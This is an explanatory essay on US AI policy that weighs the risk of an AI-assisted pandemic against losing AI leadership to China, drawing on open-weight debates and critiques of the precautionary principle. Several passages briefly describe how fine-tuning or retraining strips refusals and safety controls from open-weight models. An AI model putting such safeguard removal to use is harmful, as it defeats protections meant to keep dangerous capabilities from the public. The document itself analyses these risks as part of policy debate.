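# Biological catastrophe or losing AI leadership to China: weighing two asymmetric-loss arguments

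## What is an asymmetric-loss argument, and why does this debate contain two?

An asymmetric-loss argument is an argument that one kind of mistake is so much worse than the opposite mistake that people should guard against it even if it is unlikely. For example, manufacturers make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because a household loses far less from a hundred needless alarms than from one fire that nobody notices in time.

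Two camps in the American dispute over AI policy make asymmetric-loss arguments and reach opposite conclusions. Those who want strict safeguards on advanced AI models make the biological argument, that a single pandemic started with AI's help would do far more harm than years of excess caution. Those who want faster development, or want companies to publish their models for anyone to use, make the leadership argument, that losing the US and allied lead in AI to China would do far more harm than having too few safeguards.

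### The rule with one catastrophe in it

Suppose a government is considering a precaution that costs C dollars. Some harm of size L may or may not happen, and the precaution lowers its probability by an amount Δp. On average the precaution saves Δp times L, so it is worth taking when

Δp × L > C

If a pandemic would kill 30 million people and each life is valued at 5 million dollars, the loss L is 150 trillion dollars. A precaution that costs 15 billion dollars breaks even if it lowers the probability of that pandemic by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. That reduction saves an expected 3,000 lives, worth 15 billion dollars in total.

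The numbers are round and open to dispute, but disputing them weakens the argument less than one might expect. Someone who thinks the estimated loss is ten times too high still has to approve the precaution if it lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. Much of the appeal of asymmetric-loss arguments is that when L is enormous, large errors in everything else seem not to matter.

The rule uses only the change in the probability of a pandemic, not the total probability. If the chance is 5% and stays at 5% after the precaution, the precaution is worthless, but if the chance is 0.1% and the precaution halves it, the saving is 75 billion dollars. The change in a risk that a policy causes is called its marginal effect. It is much harder to estimate than the size of the danger, which people on both sides of this debate tend to quote instead.

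### The biological argument as its holders state it

In July 2026, *Behind the Curtain*, a column in the American news outlet Axios, reported that when its writers privately ask AI leaders which AI risk worries them most, almost all name an engineered pathogen that spreads too quietly and too fast for anyone to stop. In this scenario, a state or a well-funded individual uses a powerful model to work out how to make a known pathogen more dangerous. They then use cheap gene-synthesis tools to turn the design into a real organism, which spreads before health authorities understand what they are looking at. Axios calls the scenario unlikely but plausible. The column doesn't attribute the private answers to anyone by name, so it is good evidence of what the industry's leaders fear but weak evidence of how probable it is.

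The column cites a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 even with efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% without them. According to MIT Sloan, which published an account of the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. The 12% is therefore not the chance of a pandemic. A bad enough cyberattack could cause a loss of $100 billion, which is one fifteen-hundredth of the loss in the example above. The gap of eight points or more between the two figures is closer to what the rule requires because it estimates the difference that mitigation makes, but it combines all mitigations and all kinds of catastrophe.

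Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the fullest statement of the argument by someone who builds these systems. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the observation that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who would like to kill thousands usually cannot do the laboratory work. Amodei fears that an AI model could coach the loner through the process over weeks or months, much as a technical support line helps a customer who knows nothing about computers. People with the motive would then gain the ability, and one of them among many millions of users would be enough to carry out a mass killing.

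Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible. But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, possibly with millions of deaths. He takes the asymmetric-loss step when he concludes from this risk that "we have no choice but to take serious measures to prevent it". He also argues for doing this work in advance because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment across whole populations, so most of the damage may come before any response.

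Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have, such as the internet. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own tests showed substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". A later section discusses how well such tests predict a real attack. Uplift is only one part of the probability that the rule needs, because the probability also depends on how many groups try to start a pandemic. If no group tries, tripling the success rate adds nothing to the danger. If exactly one group tries in the next ten years, with a success rate of one in a thousand, tripling that rate adds 0.2 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 300 billion dollars at the loss assumed above.

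Amodei considers this the best objection to his view and says he has rarely heard anyone raise it. An attack that takes months may require more patience than most violent people have, may well infect the attacker, and is hard to aim. He replies that these deterrents are flimsy protection, since motives change and the hijackers of September 2001 showed how much time and effort committed terrorists will spend. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves the number of likely attempts unknown, and the marginal effect of any safeguard depends directly on that number.

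Amodei weighs millions of deaths against a much smaller cost. Anthropic runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, and on some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money, so he wanted governments to step in eventually, and by June he thought the time had come. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks, following the example of the agency that certifies American aircraft. Biological weapons are one of the four dangers the tests would cover.

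### A second catastrophe on the other side

Advocates of the leadership argument can accept every step of this arithmetic except the value of C. The price of a classifier, they reply, is the smallest part of what caution costs. Rules that delay American models, or keep them off the market, also raise the probability that China takes the lead in AI, and if that would be a catastrophe too, then even a small rise in its probability may dwarf the engineering bill. With the second danger included, a precaution is worth taking only when

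(fall in pandemic probability × pandemic loss) > (ordinary cost + rise in probability of losing leadership × loss from losing it)

If the 15-billion-dollar precaution lowers the probability of the pandemic by 0.05 percentage points, it saves an expected 75 billion dollars, a net gain of 60 billion under the one-sided rule. But if losing the lead to China would cost as much as the pandemic, 150 trillion dollars, a rise of 0.04 percentage points in the chance of that loss cancels the whole gain. Nobody can measure either probability to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so a precaution that looked clearly worthwhile under the one-sided rule now depends on two guesses.

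Some people in this debate believe in both catastrophes, and Amodei is the clearest case. In the January essay he says that people should probably worry substantially more about the use of AI to seize power than about its use by lone attackers, and he lists the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits. In June he compared a nation with powerful AI confronting a nation three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also argues that caution can be dangerous, because if companies in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

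He avoids contradicting himself by using a different tool for each danger: tests and release powers restricted to specific risks at home, and a refusal to sell China the chips and chip-making equipment its AI industry depends on. This works because the two-sided rule applies to policies, and the two terms conflict only when a single policy changes both probabilities.

Even people who share most of Amodei's premises can dispute whether caution changes the second probability. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, titled *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, one reader objected that the difficulty of getting rivals to agree to a slowdown is about as hard to predict as the behaviour of future AI systems, which Amodei thinks pessimists predict too confidently. The reader also asked how anyone knows that China would refuse if a group of countries bargained in earnest. Amodei partly agrees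 where biology is concerned. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thinks this may be one narrow area where it has a chance, because dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism either. The more fully China adopted the same biological safeguards, the less they would reduce the United States' lead, and the closer the new term would be to zero.

Some precautions already leave that term close to zero. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, helped to organise an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories want a law requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer. They disagree about much else in AI policy. They include Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief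 AI officer, but also Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and the head of policy at EleutherAI, a group known for publishing open models. They concede that the evidence on AI and present biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but support screening because it is well understood and causes little disruption, and because many of the largest suppliers already do it voluntarily. The burden falls on sellers of DNA and no AI laboratory has to slow down, so the one-sided rule is enough to settle the case.

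### Why open-weight models are at the centre

There is no such agreement on open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Many people loosely call these models "open source", although the developers usually keep the training data and training code private.

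The companies behind closed models such as Claude run them on computers they control, so they can watch for suspicious requests, put a classifier between the model and the user, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these safeguards. It cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, make them run the classifier, or recall the copies. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, because a modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe open-weight models as having "no undo button".

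For anyone who accepts the biological argument, this makes a mistaken release far worse than a mistaken launch of a closed model, since the danger lasts as long as the copies do. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this point, even though some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They want developers who plan to release weights to start safety reviews at lower levels of capability. But they also observe that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the added danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, which fits a state or an organised group better than the loner in Amodei's essay. Keeping weights private also has drawbacks, which belong on the right-hand side of the rule. Outside researchers cannot study the models directly, hospitals and others with sensitive data cannot run them on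 their own premises, and control of the technology stays with fewer companies.

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). An American ban on publishing weights would still let any would-be attacker download the Chinese models, so it might lower the probability of a pandemic very little. It might also push developers around the world towards building on Chinese models, one of the outcomes that advocates of the leadership argument fear most.

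Publishing American weights also creates a problem for the same advocates, because China can download them too. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. An open release could therefore help keep the world on American technology while also giving that technology to China, and it is not obvious which effect on the American lead is larger.

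## Who says that losing to China is the greater danger, and what do they claim?

Most of the people who make the leadership argument in public are American technology investors. Marc Andreessen published the best-known early version in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded.

Andreessen dismisses the fears that AI will decide to kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality, but accepts that it will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He argues that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance in the technology and the West does not. The Chinese Communist Party, he writes, sees AI purely as a means of controlling a population and intends to spread that use wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money or provides popular apps such as TikTok.

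Andreessen concludes from this that large companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can, that there should be "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", and that government and industry should together make Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs reproduces these proposals in a copy of the essay that he put online with hostile notes in the margin. Andreessen also borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War slogan "We win, they lose", which Fortune (2023) quoted in its report on the essay.

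Andreessen holds his opponents to a stricter standard of proof than himself. He complains that people who fear AI will kill everyone offer no testable hypothesis and fall back on "You can't prove it won't happen!", but he gives no test, probability or date for his own claim about China. He could answer that China is a real state with declared aims, whereas a murderous AI is a conjecture. That would be a fair answer about China's intentions, but it wouldn't show whether any particular American rule would bring Chinese dominance closer.

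### From a California bill to national policy

The first big legislative fight over the two asymmetric-loss arguments took place in California. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been taken to court if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. The first catastrophe the bill listed was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it came close to putting the biological argument into law.

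a16z campaigned against the bill, and so did Meta, OpenAI and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Many opponents argued that a developer who publishes weights cannot answer for what strangers do with them, so the bill would put an end to the largest open releases. Wiener met part of this complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. China entered the dispute as a reason why damage to American companies would matter. OpenAI, for example, wrote that AI's importance for national security and competitiveness made it a matter for federal law. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 for a different reason. He thought a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public false confidence while smaller ones did harm.

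In July 2025 the Trump administration made the leadership argument national policy. *America's AI Action Plan* describes a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and it encourages American companies to publish open-weight models. It would also require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for government experts to test frontier models for biological and other security risks. The administration evidently saw no conflict between winning the race and taking some precautions against a pandemic.

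David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, argued in an autumn 2025 interview that if developers needed Washington's permission to release models, "we will lose the AI race to countries like China" (transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025*, 2026). He said that developers release a new model every three or four months, while some applications for chip export licences had waited two years, so a model might be obsolete before officials approved it. He added that large companies would cope because they can afford good lobbyists, but two founders in a garage could not.

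Sacks also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic denied the charge. By Sacks's account, a lawyer in the audience had heard Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, admit that California's later and milder transparency law, SB 53, was a step towards a system of pre-approval. Sacks was right at least about where Anthropic was heading, since Amodei proposed government blocking powers in June 2026.

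### Kimi K3 and the "DMV for AI"

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outscored leading American models on some tests. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He blamed American bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He still wanted the country to address risks "in a targeted way".

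Kimi K3 is weaker evidence for this than Sacks suggests. Congress had passed no approval law when Moonshot built the model, so such a law cannot explain how China caught up. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more generally that China is closing the gap, but not because the United States regulates AI too much. Sacks has a better argument about the future. A country with a three-year lead could absorb a six-month wait for approval, but in June Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, so the same wait would use up most or all of it.

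In August Sacks wrote more bluntly that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He said it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports the exchange and disagrees with Sacks. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. The restaurants show that regulation need not kill competition, but they are not competing with a foreign rival, and a labelling rule does not delay a new model for months. The nuclear example is the closest to what Amodei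 proposes.

By September Sacks had said more about what he would accept. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that AI companies could discuss slowing down together. Sacks replied that they should make their own products safe, and slow down on their own if necessary, without asking for anything in return. He supported transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. He wanted the threat of product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline the companies, as Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He consistently opposes requiring companies to ask permission first.

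Advocates of the leadership argument agree that America must not lose, but they mean at least four different things by "losing". Each version of the argument needs different evidence and is a reason to oppose different safeguards.

### China dominates every rival

In the gravest version, the winner of the race gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument has four premises:

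1. AI will become so powerful that a lead in it can confer that kind of dominance.
2. China could gain such a lead.
3. China's government would use it to entrench authoritarian rule at home and extend it abroad.
4. The safeguard in question would make this noticeably more likely.

Andreessen writes mainly about what the Chinese government wants, and hardly explains how a lead in AI turns into dominance. His argument against restricting AI makes that harder to believe. He says restrictions are futile because AI is only "math and code" and will soon be everywhere, like air. If no government can keep that knowledge from criminals, China would struggle to keep it from the United States. He could reply that dominance depends on chips, factories and wide adoption, which do not spread as easily, but he does not develop that argument in the essay.

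Sacks has also undercut the first premise. In the 2025 interview he was reassured that five American companies kept overtaking one another and that no model had used its own intelligence to pull ahead of the rest. If that pattern continues, a lead of a few months decides very little. Amodei, who thinks a three-year lead would be overwhelming, is better placed to make this version of the argument than most people who cite China to reject his proposals.

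This version counts against any rule that seriously delays the most capable American models, especially licensing with long queues. It hardly applies to cheap safeguards such as DNA screening and classifiers. It also counts against open weights, since China can download them too. Horowitz replies that keeping secrets was always a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, according to a16z's summary of his talk, *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026). The summary's only evidence is their nationality; it cites no theft. A partial leak after some months would also help China less than a free download on the day of release.

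### The world runs on Chinese models

Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, told a conference in October 2025 that open-source AI was "China's game right now" (Nolan, 2025). Horowitz thinks the consequences are cultural as well as commercial. In its summary, a16z blames the Biden administration for favouring closed models and so giving "cultural dominance to Beijing's weights". It claims that the values in those weights will shape how billions of devices treat subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech.

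This would be a great loss only if developers around the world build on the best cheap model they can download, and that model would otherwise be Chinese. The values its makers trained into it would also have to survive in the products people build with it and change what users believe. Finally, American open-weight models would have to be able to win those developers back if regulators left them alone.

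The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the models' values would survive. Anyone who can remove the safety training from an open-weight model can remove the censorship too. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining is less likely to remove a subtle slant that nobody has noticed, and many developers will never retrain the models. So Chinese models would probably have some influence, but that falls far short of the cultural dominance Horowitz describes.

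This version of the argument counts only against limits on open weights. Congress could require licences for every closed model without making Chinese open-weight models more attractive to developers who want to download weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes this narrower argument, that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

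Washington could also discourage the use of Chinese models directly. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan, predicted after Kimi K3 that the administration would eventually see the advantage of creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around them. Sacks called this use of regulation completely unacceptable, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, and complained of a duopoly of closed American laboratories. His objection suggests that he fears concentrated power at home as well as China. In August he wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

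### America declines by degrees

Horowitz also describes a more gradual danger. In The a16z Show's *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026), he says America gained its military, economic and cultural influence by winning the Industrial Revolution with superior technology. If it loses its edge in AI, he argues, "the entire world will lose as well", because no other country gives so many people a chance to succeed or protects their freedoms so firmly.

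In a July 2026 letter organised by Microsoft (2026), American companies argue that American leadership should be judged by whether AI spreads into every sector of the economy, rather than by whether one company has the best model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models.

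This version depends on technological leadership producing national power and on safeguards slowing the spread of AI enough to matter. Historians could test the first premise and economists could at least estimate the second, so this version is the easiest of the four to check. But the loss is gradual and partly recoverable, so it belongs among the ordinary costs in the rule from the previous section and is not a second catastrophe. If a set of safeguards made the American economy 0.1% smaller, it would cost roughly 30 billion dollars a year. Against the 150-trillion-dollar pandemic used in that section, those safeguards would break even if they lowered the yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points. That cost is still serious, and it is a reason to prefer cheaper safeguards.

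Some advocates see public fear of AI as a cause of decline. Horowitz complains that over 70% of people in China are optimistic about AI, compared with fewer than 30% in America. Sacks told the chief executive of Salesforce much the same in January 2026, citing Stanford research on optimism in different countries, according to Fortune (2026). The investor Gavin Baker thinks this pessimism endangers American leadership and blames Amodei for some of it. On this view, warning about pandemics does damage even if no legislature acts on the warning. Amodei answers that the public distrusts AI companies because they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

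### The leader sets safety practice

Simon Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that American leadership would make AI safer. He accepts that open-weight models pose safety problems of their own. But he expects Chinese laboratories to publish capable models whatever Washington does, and he thinks American laboratories are better equipped to make such models safe. He notes that the United States has more AI safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could develop ways to remove dangerous biological and cyber capabilities from a model, and guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. If Americans leave the field, he argues, malicious actors anywhere in the world will be able to download more dangerous Chinese models.

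Hedlin opposes only a ban on open weights. He proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would favour secure American open-weight models where they suit the work. The leading closed laboratories would sell others the right to train open-weight models on their outputs, a technique known as distillation.

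A terrorist doesn't have to use the most popular model. Even if 95% of the world's developers move to a safe American model, anyone planning an attack can still download a dangerous Chinese one that stays online. A larger American market share might well reduce careless or opportunistic misuse, but it would do little to stop a determined group looking for help with a pathogen.

Hedlin proposes a better way to reach that goal, which is to change the Chinese models themselves. He suggests sharing new safety methods with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks China would be more willing to agree to common standards if both countries had frontier open-weight models that the standards would cover, because otherwise an American proposal would look like an attempt to cripple the Chinese industry. Both steps depend on Chinese cooperation,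 and the first also depends on a technical advance that nobody has yet made. According to a Tech Policy Press commentary arguing that government risk reviews should cover open models, removing the safety controls from some of them takes only minutes.

### What the advocates say about biological weapons

Hedlin treats biological misuse as a real danger and builds his case around it. Some other defenders of open models play it down. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* claims that think-tank analysts who study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks misunderstand them, and that an open ecosystem will find security flaws and safety problems sooner. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), though he was talking about the harms of AI in general.

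Others leave the problem to existing law. Andreessen points out that making a bioweapon is already a crime, and says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argues more cautiously in Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, that existing laws may already address many of the risks people attribute to AI. Criminal law deters people who fear prison, but it is much less likely to deter someone prepared to die in the attack, and a conviction after a pandemic comes too late to save the victims. SB 1047 would have acted earlier by placing duties on the company that supplies the model.

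Product liability, which Sacks prefers, covers that company without making it wait for approval. Liability works well for ordinary harms, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but the damage from a pandemic would far exceed what a company could pay. Investors valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars in May 2026. If a court took the whole company after the 150-trillion-dollar pandemic in the earlier example, the victims would recover about two-thirds of one per cent of their losses. A company that can lose at most its own value has too little reason to guard against a loss 150 times larger. An American court would also have trouble collecting anything from a Chinese developer.

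Andreessen's other answer is that governments and companies should use AI for "biological defense". He argues that whatever makes a model useful to an attacker also makes it useful to the far larger number of people trying to stop him. This is his strongest reply because such defences would help against natural diseases and against attackers using foreign models, which no American restriction can do. But defences take time to build, and Amodei's point about the head start a pathogen has over vaccines and treatment applies here. A safeguard on the model might provide that time. Jacobs wonders who would pay for the defences, and suspects that Andreessen welcomes government funding and objects only to regulation.

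### Who profits from the argument

Jacobs bluntly accuses Andreessen of self-interest. He writes that Andreessen denounces the motives of people who earn a living by criticising AI but never examines his own, although Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds. Sacks also invests in AI, and Nvidia sells the chips that nearly everyone uses to run it. In the May 2026 talk, Horowitz openly called power "sort of a feature of our offering" to the founders his firm backs, and gave as one example a meeting with the right people in Congress to help "get the regulation correct".

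Andreessen has also remarked on how well the China argument works, saying in 2023 that as soon as anyone raises China in Washington, "it's a completely different conversation" (Mollman, 2023). Critics may take this as a sign that he uses the argument because it is effective lobbying, but he would notice the same effect if he sincerely believed it.

Advocates of AI regulation are also accused of serving commercial interests. Andreessen compares them to the coalition behind Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers stood to make money from the ban. Sacks counts Anthropic among the bootleggers, since expensive rules might keep smaller rivals and open-weight models out of the market. Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported rules that exempt smaller companies or apply only to the most advanced models, and that he wants to leave room for open weights.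 A company's commercial interests don't always predict its position. OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models, later signed the Microsoft letter.

Andreessen gives the best reply to such accusations when he writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He then calls his opponents a cult, but the principle is sound. A financial interest does not make a claim false, though it does affect how much anyone should take on trust. Kimi K3's test scores are the same whoever cites them, but the claim that an approval system would make America lose its lead is a forecast, and so far it comes mostly from people whose companies the system would regulate or whose investments it would affect.

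## Do two claims of catastrophe cancel out?

Each side in this dispute accuses the other of risking a catastrophe. Someone who hears both accusations may conclude that they cancel out, and that governments can ignore both pandemics and Chinese dominance and choose whatever is cheapest or most convenient. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this kind of conflict for decades, mostly in debates about pesticides, nuclear power and the climate.

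Those arguments concern the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before science has proved it is real. The principle comes in many versions, but in 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that they share a structure. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that each version specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy.

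### When a mere possibility is enough

Manson calls one extreme version the catastrophe principle. Under this principle, if an activity might lead to a catastrophe, for all anyone knows, the government should impose the remedy, and nobody has to estimate a probability. People rely on it when they say that a pandemic, or losing to China, would be so terrible that we can't take the chance.

Manson's objection to it adapts an old reply to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in the Christian God even if you doubt that he exists, because believing requires little sacrifice and unbelief might bring eternal suffering. Critics answered that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only because they fear hell. The possibility of damnation is then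 as much a reason not to believe as a reason to believe.

In the same way, Manson argues, the remedy for one possible catastrophe may lead to another. In his example, which Rendall repeats in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. That is unlikely, but the catastrophe principle requires only that it be possible.

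Applied to open-weight models, the principle leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Publishing the weights of a very capable model might lead to a pandemic.
2. The government should therefore ban publication.
3. A ban might lead to Chinese dominance.
4. The government should therefore allow publication.

Steps 3 and 4 also work in the other order, so supporters of the leadership argument can't use them to refute only the biological argument. If the government allows publication to prevent Chinese dominance, it risks a pandemic, and the principle requires the ban again. Manson's objection therefore counts equally against both arguments in this form.

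Even someone who cares about only one of the catastrophes can't decide from these arguments whether to support a ban on publication. A ban might prevent a pandemic, but it might also cause one by slowing down researchers who would have used the models to develop vaccines. Publication might either help or harm the American lead, for the reasons given earlier.

One repair would be to impose a remedy only if it is safe. A student essay, jzhao.xyz's *Final paper for PHIL321*, quotes Manson as saying that a catastrophic effect cannot compel us to impose a remedy "unless we also know" that the remedy will not itself have catastrophic results. Manson is right that the mere possibility of catastrophe does not compel a remedy. But his condition would be far too strict a test for choosing policies, because nobody can know that an AI policy won't have catastrophic results. It would also favour whichever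 option people regard as doing nothing. If publishing weights is normal, a ban would have to be proved safe but publication would not, and the reverse would hold if bans were normal.

### Why strong precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), criticises a broader version of the principle. This strong version requires officials to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility. Sunstein argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids regulating, not regulating, and every compromise between them.

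Regulation can create risks by taking away benefits. A slow system for approving medicines protects patients from bad drugs but denies them good ones. Regulation can also replace one danger with another, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal. Even the expense may cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites a disputed estimate of one death for every 7.25 million dollars of cost. By that estimate, a precaution costing 200 million dollars might kill nearly thirty people.

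A ban on open-weight AI models would take useful models away from hospitals, might push developers towards Chinese ones, and would cost money. Allowing publication might help someone start a pandemic. A compromise, such as a six-month review before each release, would leave some of both dangers in place. A government that followed the strong precautionary principle could not choose any of these policies.

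Sunstein's closest parallel to the AI case is a dispute over United States Navy exercises that may harm marine mammals. Cancelling the exercises would protect the animals but might leave the Navy less ready for war. As with AI, national security is one of the things at risk, and guarding against one danger means accepting some risk of the other.

Sunstein thinks people find strong precaution helpful only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest, which he calls a narrow viewscreen. They notice dangers that are easy to picture, dwell on how bad an outcome would be but neglect its probability, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Both camps in the AI dispute are prone to this. Covid-19 made a pandemic easy to picture, and the Cold War did the same for a contest with a communist rival. This may explain why each argument seems conclusive to the people who make it, though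 their fears could still be correct.

Defenders of precaution say Sunstein attacks a weak version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Alan Randall finds two hidden assumptions in Sunstein's argument: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal. Governments that waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease did much more harm than they would have done by acting early.

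Restricting the principle to catastrophes simplifies the AI dispute by excluding the price of classifiers and the inconvenience to hospitals. But a possible pandemic remains on one side and possible Chinese dominance on the other, so the principle still forbids both options. Randall's point about unequal risks is more promising, although it requires someone to show that one risk is larger than the other, so the possibility of catastrophe is no longer enough to rule out an option.

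### How much evidence should a catastrophe need?

Turner and Hartzell build on Manson's work by considering a stricter principle, under which a danger counts only if there is some preliminary evidence that the activity will cause the harm and some reason to think the harm would be serious. This avoids Manson's objection, because there is no such evidence that emissions cuts would lead to nuclear war. But it isn't clear how much evidence to require. Both catastrophes may meet a low standard, while a high one would exclude the uncertain dangers the principle is meant to cover.

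The stricter principle does at least require people to give evidence that connects an activity with a harm. Kimi K3's high scores are evidence that China is catching up, but not that screening DNA orders would help it do so. A test in which a model helps novices with laboratory work is evidence that the model could help an attacker. It doesn't show that a ban on publishing that model would stop an attack, because the attacker may have another model.

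The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's method for setting the standard of evidence, under which a version of the precautionary principle must never recommend against its own remedy. A government decides which harm it wants to avoid, then uses the least demanding standard that gives consistent advice. For open weights, if the bare possibility of harm were enough, the principle would both require and forbid a ban, so the government would raise the standard. If the evidence that publication leads to pandemics is better than the evidence that a ban leads to Chinese dominance, then at some standard only the pandemic still counts, and the government should impose the ban. If the evidence about the ban is better, the government should allow publication. If the evidence is equally strong on both sides, no standard separates them.

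Steel's method gives priority to the better-supported catastrophe, but it treats evidence as pass or fail. It ignores a danger that falls just below the evidence threshold, even if that danger would be a hundred times worse than one that falls just above it and counts fully.

*The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) makes a similar complaint about people who worry about human extinction. When critics compare their reasoning to Pascal's wager, the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that religious threats have too little evidence to count, whereas threats such as runaway technology have enough. Munthe, a philosopher, replies that any such cut-off is arbitrary. He adds that it is odd to dismiss a terrible danger because it is uncertain when the whole case for worrying about extinction is that terrible dangers matter even if they are uncertain.

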